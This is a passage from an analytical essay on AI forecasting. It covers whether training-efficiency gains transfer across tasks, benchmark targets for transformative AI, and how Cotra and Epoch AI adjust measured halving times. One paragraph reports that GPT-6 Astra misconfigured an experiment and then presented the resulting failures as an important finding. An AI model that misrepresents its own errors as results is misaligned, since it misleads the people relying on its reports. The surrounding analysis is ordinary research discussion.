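Across all 19 networks, including the weakest, accuracy on the new datasets did rise with ImageNet accuracy. Their results fit Fang and colleagues' suspicion that the early ideas from ImageNet research carried over widely and the later ones less so. They also cite Tuggener and colleagues, who trained 500 designs from scratch on another group of datasets and found that accuracy there was only weakly related to ImageNet accuracy.

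However, none of these results measures compute. If a new network matched an old one's accuracy on leaf disease with a tenth of the operations, Fang and colleagues' method would show no progress despite the large efficiency gain. To find out how much of the 44-fold gain carries over, someone would have to repeat Hernandez and Brown's fixed-score measurement on each new dataset.

### Changes to the Transformer

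In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a wide range of published changes to language models in a single codebase. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and English–German translation. They generally kept either the number of parameters or the number of operations about equal. Most changes made no meaningful difference. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for mistakes, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

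Most of the changes that did help were small ones, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase the study used. Most of these helped in pre-training, fine-tuning and translation. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that published gains fail to carry over between research teams than that real gains fail to carry over between language tasks. It gives little evidence about whether gains carry over to less similar tasks.

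In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They trained a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions (their count of 20 includes the standard model) on the same 23 billion tokens, and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 benchmarks. They also trained the standard model three times with different random seeds to see how much scores varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modified versions scored higher than the standard model, five scored lower, and twelve were indistinguishable from it.

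Both changes produced gains of less than one percentage point. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, so some of the failures might be fixable. But an improvement that needs retuning at every new size is less useful to a forecaster than one that works unchanged.

They also found that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Replacing the Transformer's softmax function, which makes each token's attention weights sum to one, with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Another change to the same function raised the loss by 3 per cent and lowered accuracy by 6 points. The mismatch occurred mainly with changes to the output of the attention step. Even so, a rate measured on loss, such as the eight-month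 halving time of Ho and colleagues, may not carry over exactly to the abilities people want from a model.

### Methods optimised on a single task

Several teams have optimised a method for one task and then tried it on others without changing it. This almost directly tests Cotra's worry about benchmarks that researchers can optimise for.

Teney and colleagues let the shape of a Transformer's nonlinear functions adapt to one dataset, then fixed those shapes and trained new models from scratch on other datasets. On simple exercises such as adding four-digit numbers, the adapted designs learned two to three times as fast as the standard Transformer. Little of this benefit carried over, except between closely related exercises such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed, and many of the adapted designs did worse than the standard one on other exercises. On stories, Shakespeare,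 Wikipedia and computer code, the improvements were small but carried over much better. All of the models were tiny by current standards, but the experiment suggests that the largest gains on narrow tasks may be the least general, which is a reason to distrust a fast rate of efficiency improvement measured on a narrow benchmark.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the program that teaches a simulated robot to move. Its developers tested one program from each of four tasks on eight other tasks. Three of the programs beat the fixed baseline on six or seven of the eight, and the fourth beat it on only two. The system later found a better program for that fourth task, so the weak result may not apply to the newer program. The developers explain that some parts of a program transfer better than others because a schedule based on the fraction of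 training completed adapts to a run of any length, while a constant that suits the size of one task's rewards may be wrong for another.

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an automated research system called Arbor improved the software around an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Arbor used feedback from only one benchmark, BrowseComp, and raised accuracy on its held-out questions from 45.3 to 67.7 per cent. Without further changes, the same software raised accuracy on two other tests from 25.5 to 31.5 per cent and from 61 to 69 per cent. In percentage points, those gains are about a quarter and a third of the gain on BrowseComp. The larger one barely exceeds its margin of error, and points on different tests aren't directly comparable. But if similar methods for saving training compute lose as much of their benefit on new tasks,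 a rate of efficiency gains measured on a benchmark would need a substantial correction.

### Better data or better models

Gains from better training text may carry over to other tasks differently from gains in the model, because text can suit one test more than another. In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (September 2026) measured the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and one public text dataset (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained models using combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

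At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, together they would reduce it 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2025 text and recipe directly with the 2019 ones, efficiency had improved only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. So the two gains must overlap, unless noise explains the difference.

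The Pile, one of the older collections in the experiment, shows how much the choice of test matters. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, whereas OpenWebText contains only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The Pile looked much worse on OLMES, and Patel and Han suggest that its specialised material may help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different figures. Their estimate for the Pile is also less reliable than the others because it is extrapolated.

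The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for large models. Patel and Han think small models gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text. They also argue that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large runs possible, a benefit that no experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can show.

Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. In Anson Ho's summary of the argument for Epoch AI, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Ho largely agrees that data is a main source of the measured gains. He thinks tuning models to benchmarks should make forecasters slightly more sceptical of fast progress, but not much more, since models do generalise to some extent, though he says he can't be more precise.

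In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple openly selected training data to suit particular benchmarks. They ranked web documents by their similarity to the benchmarks' practice questions, usually kept the top tenth of the text, and trained more than 500 models. When they selected text to suit the same ten benchmarks they used for scoring, models needed less than half as much compute as with a strong existing filter, and about a fifth as much as with unfiltered text. But these models did worse on broader abilities.

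The team then chose text to suit 39 other benchmarks and scored the resulting models on the original ten. These models still matched or beat those trained with the existing filter. Data aimed at a varied set of tasks can help on tasks outside the set, although all of these were tests for language models and many were probably similar. The Apple researchers also point out that every data filter has a target, even if unstated. The developers of the existing filter had picked their examples of good text by trying out candidates on standard benchmarks.

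### What made nanochat cheaper

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training the small model nanochat cost $73 seven years later. We can ask which parts of this 600-fold saving would carry over to other tasks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a rough split of the saving into four factors.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Fewer training operations? | Would it carry over? |
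|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No | Yes, to almost any training run |
| Optimisations for a particular set-up | 2.5 | No | Mainly to similar models on similar chips |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes | Probably to other Transformers |
| Better data | 8 | Yes | Only where similar text is useful |

Cheaper hardware would help to train a transformative model, but it should not be counted in a halving time for training compute. Cotra's model already includes the falling price of computation, so a forecaster who also put the factor of 6 into the requirement curve would count cheaper hardware twice.

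The optimisations Byrnes describes make better use of a chip without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation and made some training runs three times as fast. Developers must redo much of this work when their hardware or the size of their models changes. The gains are also limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

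Better learning algorithms are the most likely to lower the compute needed for other tasks, because most of the changes that passed Narang and colleagues' test helped on several language tasks. But Byrnes's factor of 5 comes entirely from language models, so it is weaker evidence about tasks like motor control.

The data factor is the hardest to judge. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text. The comparison used tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Byrnes would be shocked if the better data had not played a major role. Educational text would probably also help with other exams and much office work, but it seems less likely to help with controlling a robot.

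The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on how much of the gain carries over. A 600-fold saving over seven years is a halving every 9 months. Only the algorithm and data factors reduce the number of operations, and together they give a 40-fold gain, or a halving every 16 months. If none of the data gain carries over, the remaining 5-fold gain from algorithms gives a halving every 36 months. If 1.5 of the three halvings from data carry over, the number of operations halves every 22 months.

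These figures are only illustrations. Byrnes offered the split as a plausibility check, had not examined nanochat in detail, and claimed no expertise in training language models. But the calculation shows that the same comparison can give a halving time of 9 or 36 months, depending on what a forecaster counts as progress towards the target.

### Telling general gains from specific ones

The most informative check is to freeze a method and measure how much compute it saves on a task that wasn't used to develop it. If the method cuts compute eightfold (three halvings) on its own benchmark and twofold (one halving) on the new task, the transfer multiplier for that gain is one third. Such measurements are rare, so forecasters usually have to rely on indirect signs.

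| What to check | Sign of a general gain | Sign of a specific gain |
|---|---|---|
| How developers chose the method | They tried it on many different tasks | They repeatedly tried variants on the test they report |
| Who has reproduced it | Other teams, in their own code and with ordinary settings | Only its inventors, or only after careful tuning |
| How it works | It adjusts to the task, for example by using relative schedules | It relies on constants or data that suit one task |
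| Results on other tasks | The gain stays about the same as the tasks become less similar | The gain shrinks quickly or turns into a loss |
| Results on other measures | Loss and benchmark scores improve together | One improves while the other stays flat or gets worse |
| Where the saving comes from | The model learns more from the same varied text | The text has become more like the test |

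## Choosing a target when transformative AI is not a benchmark

Researchers can test whether an efficiency gain on one task carries over to another only if both tasks have scores. Transformative AI has no score, so forecasters have no level of performance to hold fixed and no two training runs to compare. The ImageNet curve is measured, from AlexNet's training run to EfficientNet's, whereas every point on the curve of training compute required for transformative AI is an estimate, including the one for 2020.

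Forecasters usually choose a specific task that AI might do, such as writing a scientific paper or replacing a team of programmers, and estimate the compute needed for that instead of for transformative AI. But the compute needed to do something for the first time can differ greatly from the compute needed to do it again, and researchers have mostly measured the latter.

### Reaching a capability first

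Measuring efficiency gains at a fixed score leaves out any compute that the first system to reach that score saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet needed far less compute than a scaled-up version of its predecessors would have, but they did not try to quantify this saving.

Hernandez and Brown illustrated the point with Go. They imagined developers scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, which beat a world-class professional in 2016. They thought this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. A 1,000-fold reduction is about ten halvings of the compute needed. Over two or three years, that is one halving every two to four months, much faster than the 16 months on ImageNet.

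Hernandez and Brown also considered progress made before a capability first appears. For many problems, the only method available at first is brute-force search, which would take an astronomical amount of computation. Compared with brute force, the advances that make a capability possible save far more computation than any later improvement. They concluded that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards, and that their 44-fold gain might strongly understate progress in image recognition. If the same holds for transformative AI, a rate measured on a benchmark understates how fast efficiency is improving, which is the opposite of Cotra's view.

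There are three good reasons not to put the factor of 1,000 straight into a forecast. First, it is a guess, since nobody has scaled up a DQN to AlphaGo's level. Second, the example concerns a capability that researchers did reach, so the comparison leaves out problems on which no breakthrough came. Third, the brute-force argument includes progress made before 2020, which R(2020) already takes into account.

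Scaling laws can partly solve this problem. Researchers can train an old method at several practical sizes, fit a curve, and estimate how much compute it would have needed to reach a result it never achieved. Hernandez and Brown recommended this approach, but it requires the same long extrapolations that make the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers so uncertain. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute. They suggested approximating this by giving the problem to clever physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing about modern machine learning and withholding recent results from them, but they judged the experiment too expensive.

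### Repeating it more cheaply

Once a capability exists, developers can copy it by distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Epoch AI's overview gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is about a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But someone had to train BERT first, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach those capabilities for the first time. The two training runs together took 103 per cent of BERT's compute.

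Anson Ho, who wrote the overview, also argues that if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its capabilities with less compute but does not let developers reach higher capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Synthetic data can also make an efficiency gain look larger than it is if a larger model writes the text that a smaller one learns from and analysts count only the smaller model's compute.

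The distinction is less clear in practice because leading developers can also learn from their own models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, the training compute required for o3's abilities should include some or all of GPT-4.5's. Distillation also doesn't explain all catching up. Ho suspects that it helped the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but also cites Nathan Lambert's argument that Chinese developers have other ways to close the gap.

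Much of the recent news about falling AI costs is about matching performance that other models have already reached. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Both findings matter for how quickly dangerous or useful abilities spread. But we can't infer from the lag how much less compute the open-weight developers used, and neither finding measures the resources needed to surpass the best closed models.

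The first developer to reach a given level of performance also uses compute on experiments, which the usual measurement ignores. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of a finished design, and they note that architecture search widens the gap between that figure and the total compute used. A follower can skip many failed experiments because the leader has published what worked.

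These two errors affect different estimates. The ImageNet networks learned from labelled photographs, not from a stronger model, so distillation did not distort the 16-month halving time. The missing gain before AlexNet may make it too long, however. Scher's estimates for language models include distilled models, so they probably err in the other direction. A forecaster should correct each rate for the way it was obtained rather than assume that the errors cancel, since nobody has measured either error well.

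### What forecasters use as a target

Four substitutes appear in the main forecasts.

| Target | What it makes definite | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text that readers can't tell from an expert's | A score that a scaling law can predict | Experiments and other work that produces no text |
| Share of economic tasks that AI could do | A path of partial successes before full automation | How to measure the share, and whether anyone uses the AI |
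| Length of task that AI can complete | A measured trend over several years | Work other than software, and the length that would be enough |
| Combined benchmark index | One long series that covers many abilities | Any level that would count as transformative |

#### Indistinguishable text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting method from 2023, is based on the view that AI would probably be transformative if it could produce scientific work indistinguishable from a human expert's. It scores a model by the number of tokens a judge has to read to tell the model's text from the expert's.

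A scaling law can predict that number. A model's reducible loss, L − E, measures how much each token gives away, on average, about whether a human or the model wrote it. A perfect judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs a total of ln 9, or about 2.2, in the same units. The judge therefore reads about

2.2 / (L − E) tokens.

In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff estimated that human judges are slower by a factor of 53, with a 15th to 85th percentile range of about 10 to 290. They called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

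An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. If a human judge needs that many, a perfect judge needs about 105 tokens, so the reducible loss has to be 0.021. With the central values of the scaling law that Epoch AI used, reaching that loss takes at least about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute.

Under the same law, a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute, because the loss falls slowly near its floor. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for the length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which puts the requirement between about 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP with the other inputs at their central values. The Direct Approach therefore replaces a vague target with an exact one, but the uncertainty about what counts as transformative becomes uncertainty about the length.

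Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because other ways of automating good reasoning may need less compute than imitating human text. To allow for this, it moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The size of that correction is a judgment. The scaling law also comes from models trained on internet text, not scientific papers. A convincing paper is only one product of research, and a human judge who can't check the laboratory records might accept a well-written paper about an experiment that went wrong.

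#### Share of tasks

Davidson replaced the single target with a range. His model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts with AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends with AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. His best guess was that the full set needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20 per cent. His median for the full set was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, which puts the 20 per cent mark at 10³² FLOP. The model interpolates between the two.

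The factor of 10,000 is very uncertain, and Davidson gives arguments for both larger and smaller gaps. One argument for a smaller gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do even 20 per cent of the tasks, tripling a model's size might be enough to take it from 20 per cent to all of them. Training the larger model on proportionally more data would take only about ten times the compute.

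That argument assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. Davidson thinks AI is more likely to have large advantages on some tasks and weaknesses on others. The trend in language models led him to expect some benchmarks to need about 10,000 times less compute than others, and tasks across a whole economy vary more than language benchmarks do. He points out that people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. The same could happen with the tasks of 2022, and a curve fitted to the easy tasks would then poorly predict the compute needed for the last ones.

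Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) develops the idea by making the share of automated tasks depend on the compute used to run AI systems as well as the compute used to train them. Its documentation lists the fixed set of tasks as a limitation, since new tasks may appear as old ones are automated. *GATE* also treats effective compute as one quantity, so it cannot represent methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

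According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both models estimate the compute needed for full automation using the same biological reasoning as Cotra's. Measuring the share of tasks automated adds intermediate milestones, but the compute needed to reach full automation is still a guess based on the brain.

People's use of AI also lags behind what it could do. If developers manage to make AI safe, Davidson expects about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for use to spread from 20 to over 95 per cent. Workers may resist, and people may be slow to hand over decisions. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so reaching it may partly depend on things unrelated to training compute, and a requirement curve can only describe the capability.

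#### Length of task

The AI Futures Model, updated in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizons for software tasks instead of using a comparison with brains. It uses them to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach its first milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.

The forecasters still have to decide what time horizon an AI needs to replace the coding staff, and they say that they guess. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. If that relation holds, moving the threshold from a month of work to a year multiplies the compute needed by about 240, which is far less than the increase in compute for a longer text in the Direct Approach.

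The relation may also change. AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards at some point. If it does, going from a month to a year would take less than a 240-fold increase in compute. The Automated Coder also would not be transformative in Cotra's sense. The model does estimate when AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive work, but its developers describe this step from research skill to general ability as very rough.

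#### A combined index

An index does not depend on any one test. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, new benchmarks can replace old ones as models master them. The index grew out of the same method that produced the estimate of an efficiency gain of about six times a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

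The number 174 has no meaning outside the index, however, and no one knows which score, if any, would correspond to a tenfold rise in economic growth. Scores can also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Mantell and Stewart give Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166. The scores probably differ because Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as results come in, but the difference is as large as the gap between the two models.

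### How the substitutes fare on recent models

In 2026, leading models reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the test appeared in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 per cent, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent for that model. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent.

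A forecaster who chose ARC-AGI-3 as the target in March would now have to say that transformative AI has arrived. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

The 100 per cent also depended on software outside the model. OpenAI's models ran with an adapter that, as MindStudio explains, preserves their reasoning from one step to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 on the same set-up. The adapter therefore raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, enough to move it ahead of that result, without any further training. The amount of training compute the test requires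 is not well defined unless the forecaster specifies the software around the model.

A single index score can hide similar differences. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led overall by 166 to 164 but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. It scored 170 in mathematics. If a transformative system had to be good at both software engineering and mathematics, the lower score would matter more than the average.

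#### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 per cent.

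This does not mean that the models could do 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every submission, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A score for fluent scientific text could easily miss that mistake.

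November's two leading models had scores that were further apart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on Epoch AI's work and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65, although the two roughly tie on the index. Neither met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October, despite an index score several points higher. If the tasks and grading stayed about the same, the improvement on the benchmarks brought no visible improvement at this work.

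Epoch AI's October test had only 11 tasks, so the 17-point gap could partly reflect the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in another test of professional work, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. There is therefore only weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, but fairly strong evidence that models with equal index scores can differ a good deal in what they are useful for.

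This matters for measuring efficiency as well as for ranking models. If two models have the same index score but different abilities at work, the compute needed to reach that score is not the compute needed to reach either level of ability. If the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold, the compute needed for a given level of ability at work could fall by more or less than that.

#### Counting finished work

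Tests of whole projects come closer to measuring Davidson's share of tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

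Davidson weighted every cognitive task in the economy by its value. Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of those tasks, so this result does not mean that AI has nearly reached the 20 per cent at which Davidson's scale begins. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the projects in this and two similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but not to show that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

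The share also depends on how strictly judges define success. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects, each spread across thousands of emails, messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a higher proportion of the individual criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks.

The share of tasks a model completes can rise much faster than its score on individual criteria. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of the time. If the rate per criterion rises to 97 per cent, it will complete the task 54 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, but a small improvement near the top can still turn many almost acceptable results into acceptable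 ones. The economic effect could therefore arrive much more suddenly than a steady rise in scores suggests.

This has happened once at Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. Removing it makes the remaining test harder, so the average score will understate progress over time. To measure efficiency, researchers would have to keep the old tasks and record how much compute later models need for them.

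Kan and colleagues question whether tests should represent the economy at all. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter in only some fields. That is a sensible way to track those models' progress, but for a target defined by economic growth, the omitted work matters if it limits how fast everything else can grow.

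### Compute for training and compute for answers

Even a well-chosen task may not have a single training requirement, because developers can also use compute on a model after training it. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), whose estimate appears in Epoch AI's overview, found that early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each answer takes more compute because the model generates more tokens.

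Two models could solve a set of problems equally well with different amounts of training compute. The first might take 10²⁷ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, and the second 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. The second uses less compute in total until each has given a trillion answers, when both have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A billion people each asking three questions a day would reach that point in about eleven months.

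Which of the two training figures is the requirement depends on the aim. 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to solve a problem once, but the more expensive training run may be better for supplying cheap labour to a whole economy. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they wanted to know what systems people could build, not what it would cost to run them. For transformative AI, it is hard to separate the two questions, since a system too expensive to use widely would not raise economic growth tenfold.

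The compute used to run a model also falls as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet classified images at AlexNet's level with 18 times less computation per image after five years, a halving every 15 months. At ResNet-50's level, computation per image fell tenfold in three and a half years. They had far fewer data points for running models than for training them, but efficiency improved at similar rates in both. A forecaster who tracks only training compute would miss this progress.

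Cotra avoided the choice by fixing the compute used to run the model at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. That gives R(2020) a clearer meaning, but only for systems that run at that rate. *GATE* is more flexible because it includes both training compute and the compute used to run the model. The requirement in any year is then a curve of possible combinations, with less training compute at one end and less compute per answer at the other.

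How much training compute longer thinking can replace varies from task to task. GPQA and MATH questions have short, checkable answers, so a tenfold gain there may not carry over to tasks like judging a design or noticing that an experiment has failed, where thinking for longer may help less. The gains from other improvements made after the main training run also vary. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that individual techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

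Cheaper hardware can therefore lower the training requirement without any progress in algorithms. Cotra assumes the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so the same money would buy ten times as much computation per answer after about eight years. If longer reasoning still helps at that point, a model with less training could do the same work for the same price. Developers could also spend the savings on a larger training run, but that would leave less money for longer reasoning.

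## Turning a measured rate into a requirement curve

A forecaster chooses a target, estimates how much compute it would have taken to train in 2020, and then uses a halving time to turn that figure into a curve. Cotra used judgment to lengthen the measured halving times. Epoch AI multiplied a measured rate by an explicit correction factor. Davidson started from a rate close to Cotra's and let it change with research spending.

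### Cotra's halving times

Cotra started from three figures: 16 months for ImageNet, 13 months for mixed-integer solvers, and a range of 13 to 36 months for the six domains in Grace's report. The range came from Paul Christiano, who knew Grace's results. Cotra had not studied them in detail because most of that work predates deep learning and is hard to restate as computation saved on a fixed task. Only the ImageNet figure measures training compute.

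She then lengthened the halving times, mainly because nobody can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model. She wrote, in a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how much to lengthen them. The table gives the halving time she chose for each anchor and the transfer multiplier it implies, taking ImageNet's 16 months as the measured rate.

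| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 | Halving time | Implied multiplier | Median requirement in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 0.38 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 0.44 | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 0.44 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 0.67 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 0.67 | 10³⁴ |
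| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 0.67 | 10³⁶ |

Cotra also capped the total gain for each anchor, so the requirements fall by only about two to five orders of magnitude over eighty years.

The average halving time, weighted by the probabilities she gave the anchors, is about 29 months, which is an annual gain of 1.33 times and an overall multiplier of 0.55. Even her shortest halving time is 1.5 times the ImageNet figure, and her longest is outside Christiano's range.

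In this table, anchors with higher starting compute requirements fall faster and have a higher limit on their total reduction, because Cotra assumed that a technically harder problem leaves more room for improvement. The anchors therefore get closer together over time. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and 10 apart in 2100.

Cotra released the model in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described its estimates as "very much in flux". A reviewer there pointed out that users can replace the slope with any trend they find more plausible. For example, someone who thinks data will be the main obstacle could start from a higher requirement and enter a rate at which data collection improves.

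### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI built the correction into its 2023 Direct Approach model as a separate input:

annual growth in efficiency = baseline rate × transfer multiplier.

The baseline is the rate of progress in computer vision. Multiplying it by a factor gives the adjusted rate, and both rates are in orders of magnitude per year. The multiplier comes from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff, which Epoch AI summarised as a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a mean of −0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.488. The median is e^(−0.410), or 0.66, and the 80 per cent range runs from 0.36 to 1.24. Under this distribution, there is about a one in five chance that the multiplier is above 1, in which case the vision rate would understate the pace of progress.

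Epoch AI published two different baselines. The main description gives 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 per cent range of 0.244 to 0.775, which Epoch AI credits to Erdil and Besiroglu. The technical specification gives a normal distribution with a mean of 0.550 and a standard deviation of 0.156. Its 80 per cent range, 0.35 to 0.75, is the same as the range from an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI reported replacing in July 2023. The specification therefore looks out of date, so the calculations here use 0.4.

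Multiplying the medians gives

0.4 × 0.66 = 0.27 orders of magnitude a year.

That is an annual gain of 1.84 times and a halving time of 13.6 months. Without the multiplier, the halving time would be 9 months. With the specification's baseline of 0.550, the corrected halving time would be 9.9 months.

Cotra's 24-month halving time implies almost the same multiplier, 0.67, so for those anchors she and Epoch AI's staff made nearly the same allowance for imperfect transfer. Her halving time is longer than Epoch AI's 13.6 months because she started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate for ImageNet, while Epoch AI started from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the same benchmark.

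The multiplier applies to the number of halvings, and so to the logarithm of the annual gain. A halving time of 16 months means an annual gain of 1.68 times. A multiplier of 0.66 reduces that to 1.68^0.66, or 1.41 times, which is a halving about every two years. Multiplying 1.68 by 0.66 instead would wrongly give an annual gain of 1.11 times, a halving time of more than six years.

A multiplier is also specific to the benchmark it was estimated for. Epoch AI's staff compared transformative models with computer vision. A forecaster who swaps in a rate for language models and keeps the 0.66 assumes that language is as poor a guide to transformative models as vision is. Few people would accept that now that language models do most of the work forecasters have in mind.

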